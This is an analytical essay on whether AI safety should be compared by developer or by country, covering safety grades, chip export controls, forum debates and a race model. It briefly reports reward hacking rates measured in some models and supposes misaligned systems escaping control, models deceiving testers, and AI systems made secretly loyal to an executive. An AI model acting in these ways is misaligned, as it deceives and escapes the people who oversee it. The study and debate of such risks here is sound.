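# Comparing AI safety by developer rather than by country

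## Developers, countries and the argument for an American lead

Arguments about who should build the most powerful artificial intelligence usually compare countries, above all the United States and China. Some writers on AI risk instead compare developers, the companies that train the models, and claim that American developers differ from one another in safety more than the United States differs from China. Anthropic and xAI, for example, are both American companies that build general-purpose models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on a grade-point scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. xAI got 0.65, an F, and finished below two of the three Chinese companies.

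The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel grades companies using published material and a voluntary survey. The grades therefore describe safety practices visible to outsiders, such as tests before release, published rules, outside review and incident reports. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous a company's models are. Still, if the gap between Anthropic and xAI reflects any real difference, "America should lead" is an incomplete answer to who should build these systems, because it does not specify which American company would lead. A policy that favours American developers as a group favours xAI along with Anthropic.

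### The developers and their distance from the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability to date. One rough measure of capability is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on AI models. The index combines nine of these tests, from coding to office work, into a single score.

Three developers lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026 with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is second with GPT-6.2 Astra. That model scored 62, up 5 points from its predecessor,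 and passed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but comparisons by country usually count it as American because Google's American parent company, Alphabet, owns it.

Meta and xAI are somewhat further behind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, and some rankings list it as SpaceXAI. In July, on an older version of the index, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, while OpenAI's best model scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a harder set of tests on 27 October, the top model scored 58 and no model from Meta or xAI scored above 50.

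The Chinese developers in the safety index are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a cheap and capable model, on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Alibaba is an online retail and cloud computing group that makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a much smaller specialist. Transformer estimates that it had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Their best open models tied at 32 in the October ranking, below Anthropic's small budget model. Alibaba keeps the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, private, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

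The 32 points make China look further behind than it probably is. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that the Future of Life Institute does not grade, had a model at 46 in the same ranking, so the best-known comparison of safety practices omits what may be the Chinese developer nearest the frontier. Gaps in points also depend on which tests are used. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on the new one. These gaps do not convert into time, either. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

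Mistral, a French company, is a test case from outside both countries. Its Mistral Large 4 has 26 points in machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model scores. The Future of Life Institute remarks that Mistral came last in the safety index even though the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation. One company is weak evidence about a continent, but its example is a reason not to infer a developer's practices from its government's rules.

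### Loss of control and harmful use

The word "safety" covers two risks that can have different causes. The first is loss of control, in which a capable AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its developers intend, and people cannot stop or correct it. The second is harmful use, in which the system obeys a person, company or government that uses it to do harm.

For loss of control, the developer looks like the natural unit of comparison. The company decides how to train the model, how long to test it, and whether to hold back a release when a test goes badly, and these decisions affect the risk most directly. The harm would also cross borders, so a system that escaped its developer's control in California would threaten people in both China and the United States.

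Current models show a milder, related problem called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. The safety startup Gray Swan measured this across 25 scenarios, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, as did one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Cheating on a test falls far short of escaping human control, so the figures show only that two American developers can differ greatly on at least one kind of unintended behaviour.

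Harmful use is harder to assign to one unit, because it depends on who is doing the harm. If a customer asks for help with a cyberattack, whether the model refuses depends largely on the developer's training and filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) sets out to measure this with harmful requests, harmless ones of the same type, and common tricks for getting around refusals. The decision to publish a model's weights also belongs mostly to the developer, and publishing them can undo every other precaution.

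A developer's country most plausibly matters when the harmful user is the state. A good score on refusing strangers' harmful requests is no evidence about what a government with legal power over the company could order the company to do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, sets out the main version of this worry, which is that authoritarian rule has always needed large numbers of human enforcers and powerful AI may remove that limit on repression. According to the paper, Chinese developers work under the jurisdiction and control of the Communist Party, and the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

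American developers also do military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and the Future of Life Institute records that each gradually reversed its ban between 2024 and 2026. Since both governments have AI companies willing to serve them, the case for treating the countries differently has to rest on how the governments differ and what limits each one faces.

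Some of the dispute over developers and countries is therefore about which risk is larger. Someone who mainly fears misaligned systems has reason to look at companies, while someone more worried about automated repression has reason to look at governments. These two people can agree on every fact about xAI or DeepSeek and still disagree about whether to compare developers or countries.

### The argument for an American lead

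The argument that the United States should stay ahead in AI is older than the present models. American officials and defence companies took up the theme after China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and technology companies soon used it against regulation at home. Anthropic's *2028* is one of the fullest recent statements. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the Chinese developers whose supply of chips it wants the government to cut. Put as premises, the argument runs:

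1. AI systems powerful enough to shift the balance between states, and between governments and their citizens, will arrive within a few years.
2. Whoever leads in building them will have a large say in how people use them and under what rules.
3. American developers are safer than Chinese ones, or the American government is a better one to have such systems within its reach.
4. Policy can widen the American lead at an acceptable cost.
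5. So American policy should widen the American lead.

Even people who want America to win disagree about premise 1, that such systems are near. Anthropic expects them by 2028. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that human-level AI is imminent "a distraction". This disagreement affects what a lead means. If no such threshold is close, winning can mean that the world runs on American technology, as the former White House AI chief David Sacks put it, and selling chips to China starts to look like part of winning. Nvidia, which sells the chips, takes the same view. Anthropic means a lead in the capability of the models, which is a reason to withhold chips.

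To support premise 2, that the leader shapes the outcome, Anthropic cites its model Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 could find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had reached that level first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. It also argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks the right policies could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

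Critics reply that the race is partly an American projection. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because acting on it could make it true. That seems a fair objection to the argument's urgency and to treating China as an opponent that has already chosen to race. It is a weaker objection to the premise itself, because a state with the best hacking system in the world would have an advantage even if it hadn't sought one.

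Whether to compare countries or developers depends on premise 3. It claims that American developers are safer or that the American government is better, and these two claims address different fears. Anthropic supports the first by noting that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and the second by appealing to the difference between elected and authoritarian governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent conflates the two claims when he says "the real threat to AI safety" is any other nation setting the global standard.

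The comparison between Anthropic and xAI casts doubt on the claim about developers but not on the claim about governments. American companies could be safer on average even if the least safe of them were no safer than its Chinese rivals, and the average matters little if that company takes the lead. A defender of the argument can still rely on the claim about governments, but that claim concerns repression and military power. It gives no reason to expect an American lead to reduce the risk of losing control of a misaligned system.

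Premise 4, that policy can widen the lead, is mostly a claim about computer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes it on the grounds that smuggling is reportedly widespread and that developers such as DeepSeek have made up for some of the missing hardware with more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that finding efficient methods takes many experiments and therefore many chips.

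### Chip export controls at the end of 2026

Chip export controls are the main American instrument for widening the lead. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The bureau issued the core rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, to restrict China's ability both to buy such chips and to manufacture them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and Hogan Lovells (2026) report that the bureau confirmed in May that this part remains in force. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. China cannot easily fill the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei,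 China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Because the controls apply by country, they help every American developer, whatever its safety record.

Washington has lately loosened these rules in some places and tightened them in others. Trump abandoned a Biden-era scheme for licensing chip sales worldwide in May 2025, and later allowed sales to China of the H200, a strong Nvidia chip but not its best, with a 25% tariff. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of such chips to China at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. In November Nvidia said that it had halted H200 sales to China, though Bessent expected no change in the policy that permits them, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting American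 chips in data centres abroad. A rule of 16 November restricts such rentals and requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Companies with an American headquarters or parent can claim an exemption from the five-country requirement if they file reports, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. At least part of the rule may not take effect until February 2027, since Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. Its effect will depend on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which had resisted issuing it, according to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*.

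## The case that the country matters most

Chip export controls treat a developer's country as the most important fact about it. People who defend the controls can accept that some American companies are more careful than others. They argue that a company's country determines things the company can't decide for itself, such as which government can give it orders and whether the public hears about its mistakes.

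### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, American policy has cut off China's access to smuggled and rented chips, and the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. If an American company then releases a model that improves on earlier ones as sharply as Claude Mythos Preview did, Chinese companies have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the United States and its allies to use that time to write rules for AI and fix weaknesses in their own networks. It also expects American systems to take most of the world market, and Washington to gain leverage over Beijing, including on AI governance.

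In the other version, Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, because their developers still get American chips and train on answers collected from American models, a practice called distillation. China deploys these models faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers break into more infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere, and cheap models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres give Beijing influence over poorer countries.

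Neither story depends on which American company is in front. Anthropic mentions only a small number of leading companies, all of them American. Which company leads does seem to matter little for many of the lead's benefits, since American diplomats would have similar leverage whether the best model came from Google or xAI. Safety is different, because a company with a lead could slow down but might not. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer.

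David Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) makes the case in more openly political terms. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, gave it as testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June. He warns of "personalized state power", in which a government combines one person's voice recordings, location, purchases, social contacts and medical records to track or coerce that person. AI expands this capacity for governments in general, so Feith focuses on whether elections, courts and public debate limit its use. He wants the technology to serve systems that restrain power, and he considers Beijing the main example of a system that concentrates it.

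*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), by the bank JPMorganChase, adds the commercial forecast that companies' "success will increasingly track their country's fortunes". This forecast gives no reason to think that the careful companies will be the ones to succeed.

Critics in both China and the United States say that profit motivates Anthropic's arguments. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article carried by People's Daily Online, makes this charge in Chinese state media. Wilcox (2026) makes a similar charge in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, published on a conservative American site shortly after Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A commercial motive is a good reason to check Anthropic's premises, but it doesn't show that they are false.

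Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the premises in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects to presenting only two possible futures, and to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability in weeks. In his research, electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He also denies that China adopts technology faster than the US, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, a state that gets a model first gains less from it, and more slowly, than Anthropic supposes. His historical evidence applies well to logistics and factories but less well to hacking, where a small team can use a better model without reorganising anything else.

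Even if the stakes are as high as Anthropic thinks, someone still has to show that American control would be better. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, complained that advocates treat this as an axiom. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, USG for the US government, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of a great power, and asked whether anyone had written a justification for preferring American AGI. The post drew 87 comments on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI risk among other topics. Several comments give reasons that Anthropic and Feith leave out or mention only briefly.

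### The state can give the company orders

A company has to obey the law where it operates. If the state can order it to hand over a model, adapt one for the police, or keep quiet about either, the company can follow its own rules only until it receives such an order. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it argues that the Chinese state would have had first use of a model like Mythos if a Chinese company had built one.

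Ding grants that claim "some validity". China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a developer to share such a capability with the government. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about which companies they cover and how serious a flaw must be to require reporting. The study also raised doubts about whether the responsible ministry could handle the volume of reports, and found that Chinese researchers still contribute to vulnerability disclosures. So the Chinese state probably doesn't take first use of every flaw its companies find. This is only modestly reassuring, because with a model as valuable as Mythos, the state would need to use its power only once.

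The American government can also command companies. One commenter, Afterimage, told Tomás B. that both governments would probably take control as AI neared superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), though this would be harder in the United States. Erich Grunewald replied in the same thread that voters, a free press, the judiciary and many nonprofits might get in the way there. He thinks the Communist Party doesn't have total control either, but has much more than Western governments do.

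### Whether mistakes become visible

Grunewald also argues that the country matters even if neither government misuses AI. Some of the mistakes developers make will be warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to alert people to a larger danger before it arrives. Other companies and governments can learn from a warning shot only if they hear about it, which happens when reporters can publish, courts can demand documents and employees can leave and talk. Censorship and state control of the media weaken these channels in China, so the world is less likely to learn of reckless decisions there. Grunewald's example is the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. He concedes that the United States kept the Manhattan Project secret, but that was long ago.

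Two AI researchers who spoke out in 2026 are a small illustration of how the country can matter. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned of catastrophe. Wilcox treats this as a publicity campaign because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Even if it was, an employee who can hire or attract publicists to criticise his old company has an effective way to speak out. In China, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post about the future of AI that went viral. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), Liu broke off a passage on communism because he feared that it wouldn't get past the censors.

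Liu's post also shows that Chinese researchers can speak out to some extent. He wrote freely that everyone in AI was "fixated on destroying themselves," that he saw no choice but to join the arms race, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. A remark about politics stopped him. Two cases prove little, but the contrast is consistent with a narrower version of Grunewald's claim, that Chinese researchers can voice general alarm about AI more easily than criticism that touches the party.

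A commenter called ProgramCrafter objected that top developers publish little wherever they are, and that "equally opaque" would be a fairer description. The objection overlooks the disclosures that companies don't choose to make, which were Grunewald's main concern, though it does show that the argument is partly about developers. A free press can publish what a former employee reveals, but the company still decides whether to log its failures, invite outside testers or make departing staff sign agreements that keep them quiet. American law and journalism improve the odds of learning about any American company's mistakes, but less so for a company that keeps few records and has few worried employees.

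### Who is working on alignment

In a reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Jackson Wagner wrote that most people who compare the American and Chinese governments skip a step. They ask what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence without first asking whether the country's developers are likely to produce one. He thought China was worse placed to do so because far fewer people there worked on alignment. He asked where the Chinese equivalents were of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, or of the American and British government institutes for AI safety. He also asked whether any Chinese developer had a safety framework as detailed as Anthropic's, and whether any employee of one had resigned over safety.

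Mitchell Porter, another commenter, answered with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI on AI safety in China. According to the report, nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had appeared each month over six months, and 11 research groups were responsible for much of that work. Porter concluded that China does debate these risks, sometimes including extinction, but much less prominently than the United States. By 2026, Anthropic also acknowledged that more Chinese researchers and policy people had become concerned, but maintained that their concern had not led to American standards of practice. As of 2025, none of the 13 leading Chinese developers had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

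*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches Wagner's conclusion but attributes part of the difference in numbers to the West's general lead in AI research. If that is so, a China that had caught up with the frontier might also have more people who understood the dangers. The essay still predicts that a Chinese lead would be worse for alignment, mostly because the lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing.

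A country can also have alignment researchers without a particular company listening to them. Their published papers are as available to DeepSeek as to xAI. A company's staff, habits and willingness to delay a release don't spread as easily, and these are traits of developers. Wagner asks about safety frameworks and resignations across a whole country, but these are questions about companies.

In the test results that people quote, the gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the method and on which American models are included. Anthropic cites a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and American comparison models with 8%, a gap of 86 points. Commenters in the LessWrong thread discussed an earlier test by Cisco,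 in which DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86%. The gap there was 4 or 14 points, depending on the American model. Both tests concern harmful use by customers and provide little evidence about alignment.

A commenter called robo argued that "there's more variance within countries than between countries", citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became the disruptive champion of open software although China isn't a more libertarian country. But robo added that individual differences average out in large bureaucracies, and that 100 random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would probably value political self-determination more than 100 random Chinese people would. David J Higgs replied that companies don't hire at random, so Google's employees may not resemble Americans in general. He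 expected a government project that merged several companies to come closer to the average. If so, the country should matter more as the state takes over more of the work.

### A government afraid of losing control

Some also argue that the more authoritarian country would be less likely to lose control of AI. MattJ, replying to Tomás B., suggested that autocrats might put more restrictions on a superintelligence because they fear any opposition, and such a system could become a powerful adversary. Later writers argue that a party preoccupied with holding power has more reason than an elected government to see a runaway system as a threat to itself, and more power to stop the company that built it. They point to signs that Beijing already puts other goals ahead of speed. It has been reluctant to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from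 replacement by AI.

The chip example is weak evidence of caution. Feith offers other explanations for why China had received no H200s by April, including that it wanted to force Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, or that it was getting better American chips by smuggling and renting. GeneSmith answered MattJ's general point by citing the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which an authoritarian state took large risks during an arms race. GeneSmith expected that if the party came to believe superintelligence would secure its power, it would make building one its top priority.

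The argument also assumes that the party would notice the danger in time. An employee who saw a model deceiving its testers would have to report it upward through officials, and people in such systems have reason to avoid delivering bad news. So a frightened government might stop a dangerous project sooner once it knew about it, but take longer to find out. I can't see how to settle which effect is larger from present evidence. Either way, this is still an argument that the country matters, and the answer only affects which country one should prefer.

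### Who holds an aligned system

The remaining argument applies even if a developer succeeds at alignment. Its government could then command the developer or take over the system, and the result would depend on what that government wants and on what can stop it.

This argument holds even if developers differ greatly in how careful they are. A careful developer is more likely to produce a system that obeys, which is what a repressive government would want. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, the region of western China where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people at a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Better safety practices at a Chinese company would do nothing to prevent a more capable version of this surveillance, and might make it more dependable.

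Simple arithmetic shows what the argument does and doesn't establish. Suppose a developer has a chance *p* of building a system people can control, a controlled system has value *V* in a given government's hands, and any loss of control is worth zero, wherever it starts. The expected value is then *p* × *V*, where the developer mostly determines *p* and the country mostly determines *V*. If, to use made-up figures, *p* is 80% for a careful Chinese developer and 40% for a careless American one, the American is the better choice only if *V* is more than twice as high for the United States.

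Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction sets *V* for China at zero and prefers the American developer however careless it is. *p* matters more to someone who thinks the two governments are only moderately different. *V* is roughly the same for two American developers, so even someone who thinks the country matters most should want the more careful one to lead.

The case therefore depends mainly on how far apart the governments are, and Tomás B. said nobody had argued that point. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* makes an unusually patient attempt. It tentatively expects that the average person would live fairly well, and that a party with no fear of being overthrown might police speech less than it does now. It still prefers an American lead because it expects that under the CCP, power would stay with one or a few party leaders. It also thinks the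 best futures require moral ideas nobody has yet had, and that a pluralistic society is more likely to find them. It cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's heritage but is far more liberal, as evidence that the problem lies in the party's system of government.

Wagner's version is less speculative. American voters can replace their leaders every four years, so the country would get a few chances to change course in the early years of very powerful AI, while China might get none. This seems to me the best answer to Tomás B., because it depends on elections continuing to work but not on American leaders being wise or kind.

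For people who live in neither country, the comparison is less clear. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that the danger to everyone else depends on whether the state is aggressive. A commenter called Ben worried that Americans see their values as universal, which could make them more inclined than China to impose an order on the whole world. Anthropic and Feith, however, argue that China exports its methods. Anthropic says Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. Ding doubts that this makes other governments authoritarian, and quotes scholars of internet governance who expect no rise in repression by governments that haven't already embraced authoritarianism. Even if he is right, people who already live under authoritarian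 governments could be worse off.

The hardest objection to the argument concerns the United States itself. A commenter, sanyer, argued that any group controlling a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, which would destroy the checks and balances that made that country preferable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression, but asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control such a system. Another commenter, mako yass, thought a takeover from inside a company unlikely, because many employees would have to join a plainly illegal plot and keep it secret. Sanyer replied that AI systems could do the researchers' work, and that a chief executive could order them to make later systems secretly loyal to him.

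Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded part of this. The Daily Beast's *AI boss sounds alarm on the dangers of artificial intelligence* quotes his January 2026 essay, which called AI companies "the next tier of risk" and admitted that this was awkward for him to say. If a company could keep a superintelligence out of its government's hands, or use one to capture the government, then who held the superintelligence would depend on the character of the company's owners and managers, and *V* would depend on the developer too.

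## The case that the developer matters more

People who think the developer matters more than the country don't all mean the same thing. Some mean only that companies vary a lot. Others mean that the company largely determines the risk of an accident, or even that an American should sometimes want a foreign company to win. Evidence that companies vary doesn't establish the bolder claims.

### Three versions of the claim

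The modest version of the case is that developers in the same country differ from one another more than the average developer in one country differs from the average developer in another. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) states this most directly. It is a safety benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. When its results are grouped by the location of each developer's headquarters, they vary widely among both American and Chinese models, and the paper concludes that "provider-level factors carry greater explanatory weight than geography alone". The three lowest scorers on one of its measures came from Google, the Chinese company ByteDance and Mistral. The benchmark measures how often an agent does something unsafe under attack, so it is more relevant to harmful use than to loss of control.

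The Future of Life Institute concludes only that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one," because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed in its ranking. That could be true even if American companies were much better on average. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, does find a national pattern. Half referred to a safety framework, meaning published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, but only one of the five from companies incorporated in China had one. The index acknowledges that Chinese companies may follow rules they don't publish.

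A stronger version of the claim is that a developer's identity predicts accidents better than its nationality does. For this to be true, the practices that vary between companies must affect whether something goes badly wrong. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check this against, so people argue for it from how companies make decisions. Many of these arguments support the view that the developer matters, but not that it matters more than the country. For example, Robert Wright writes in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for*, an essay from January 2026, that responsible use of new capabilities "depends partly on who is deploying them", but he compares American-owned companies only with one another, not with Chinese ones.

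The strongest version of this case is that an American should prefer a careful foreign developer to a careless domestic one. By the simple *p* × *V* calculation, this is right when the foreign developer's better chance of keeping its system under control outweighs whatever advantage the American government has over the foreign one. Few writers, if any, defend this preference at length, and people who dislike comparing countries don't necessarily share it. One participant in an online discussion thought it imprecise and harmful to hope that "China" doesn't build AGI first, because this encourages hostility towards a whole people. But the same person strongly preferred Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Elon Musk to Xi Jinping.

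Foreigners would also have trouble identifying a careful Chinese developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports no known case of outside testers examining a Chinese system before its release. Legal barriers, language and political suspicion make it hard for foreigners to judge a company's safety culture, meaning how much weight its people give to risk when doing so takes time or money. Some Chinese companies may still be careful, but an American would need better evidence before relying on one.

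### How company decisions affect risk

With every new model, a developer decides which dangerous capabilities to test for, how many people work on alignment, and whether a bad test result delays the release. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that companies will repeatedly have to gamble on whether their latest system has become dangerous. Small differences in care would add up. As a hypothetical example, a developer that runs a 1% risk of disaster at each of ten releases has about a 10% chance of disaster overall, compared with about 40% if the risk is 5% each time.

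A few executives often have the final say. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure there linking dangerous test results to release decisions. So an xAI employee could get the same alarming result as an OpenAI employee on the same test and have less chance of changing what the company does.

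Executives also disagree about what the danger is. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that, within two days in July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments. Altman tried to support both positions. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking the US government to help create ways of slowing development if AI starts to escape human control. Worry among staff is evidently common, so companies may differ mainly in whether worried staff have any authority.

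Some of the variation may have more to do with how capable a company's models are than with its values. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21% in its discussion of governance, although all four are American. One explanation it offers is that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to publish detailed rules. If so, Amazon might write a better framework once it had a more dangerous model, even if its leaders' attitudes stayed the same.

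The argument from company decisions is also weaker in China. The Future of Life Institute thinks the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the country's regulations rather than the companies' leadership on safety, and it criticises the companies for leaving long-term safety to the government. The country they are based in may explain much of what outsiders can see of them. The developer matters most where the law leaves safety decisions to developers, as it mostly has in the United States.

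### Companies founded out of distrust

Founders of AI companies have acted on the belief that the developer matters. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, has said he wanted a counterweight to Google because he thought its leaders took the dangers too lightly. Anthropic's founders were "desperately worried" that Altman was moving too quickly and carelessly at OpenAI, according to The Spectator Australia.

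Starting a company takes a lot of money and effort, so the founders who did it over a rival's safety culture were probably sincere. But their concern about a rival doesn't guarantee that their own company will be careful. Musk went on to found xAI, which now has a failing safety grade. OpenAI and Anthropic also became competitors to the companies that had alarmed their founders, and even a careful company can make things worse if its main effect is to intensify the race.

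### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. His 2021 essay *How to make the best of the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes two ways of thinking about this, the "competition" frame and the "caution" frame. He has since gone to work at Anthropic, according to Podcasts Distilled's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025).

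In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast or too recklessly. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst result, followed by a scramble in which countries or coalitions with very advanced technology try to outgrow or attack one another. He considers negotiated limits better, and thinks the best outcome is a long period in which humanity delays irreversible steps and thinks about what it wants. People who reason this way tend to favour cooperation between great powers and less money for AI research.

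The competition frame is about who develops advanced AI first. It is best known as the contest between America and China, but Karnofsky also applied it to companies and individuals. One of his examples of a competition-minded policy is speeding up AI labs run by people likely to make wise decisions.

The case for comparing developers therefore often combines the caution and competition frames. Its supporters fear, as in the caution frame, that careless people will build a misaligned system, and some respond, as in the competition frame, by helping a careful company to win. Karnofsky gives two reasons to be suspicious of this response. He expects people to be overconfident about which countries, organisations or people are the "good guys", and he thinks the competition frame attracts people because it favours exciting and lucrative actions, such as speeding up one's own side. Anthropic's admirers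 are as prone to both biases as anyone who wants America to win. Karnofsky allows that someone might want to hurry now to gain a lead and then use it to work on safety, and he put serious weight on both frames.

How much the choice of developer matters may depend largely on how hard alignment is. An informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk got estimates of the danger ranging from under 5% to over 95%. If alignment is easy, careful and careless companies will both succeed, and it will matter more which government they answer to. If it is nearly impossible, both will fail. The choice of developer matters most in between, when care can change the result. Someone who is confident that alignment is easy, or nearly impossible, therefore has less reason to rank companies.

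### A race between teams

Many arguments about AI races assume that competition makes developers take risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a mathematical model whose competitors are teams rather than states. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and *μ*.
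- *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is large, cutting safety gains a team little.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and that outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

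Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Every team then chooses the same *s* and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

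*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

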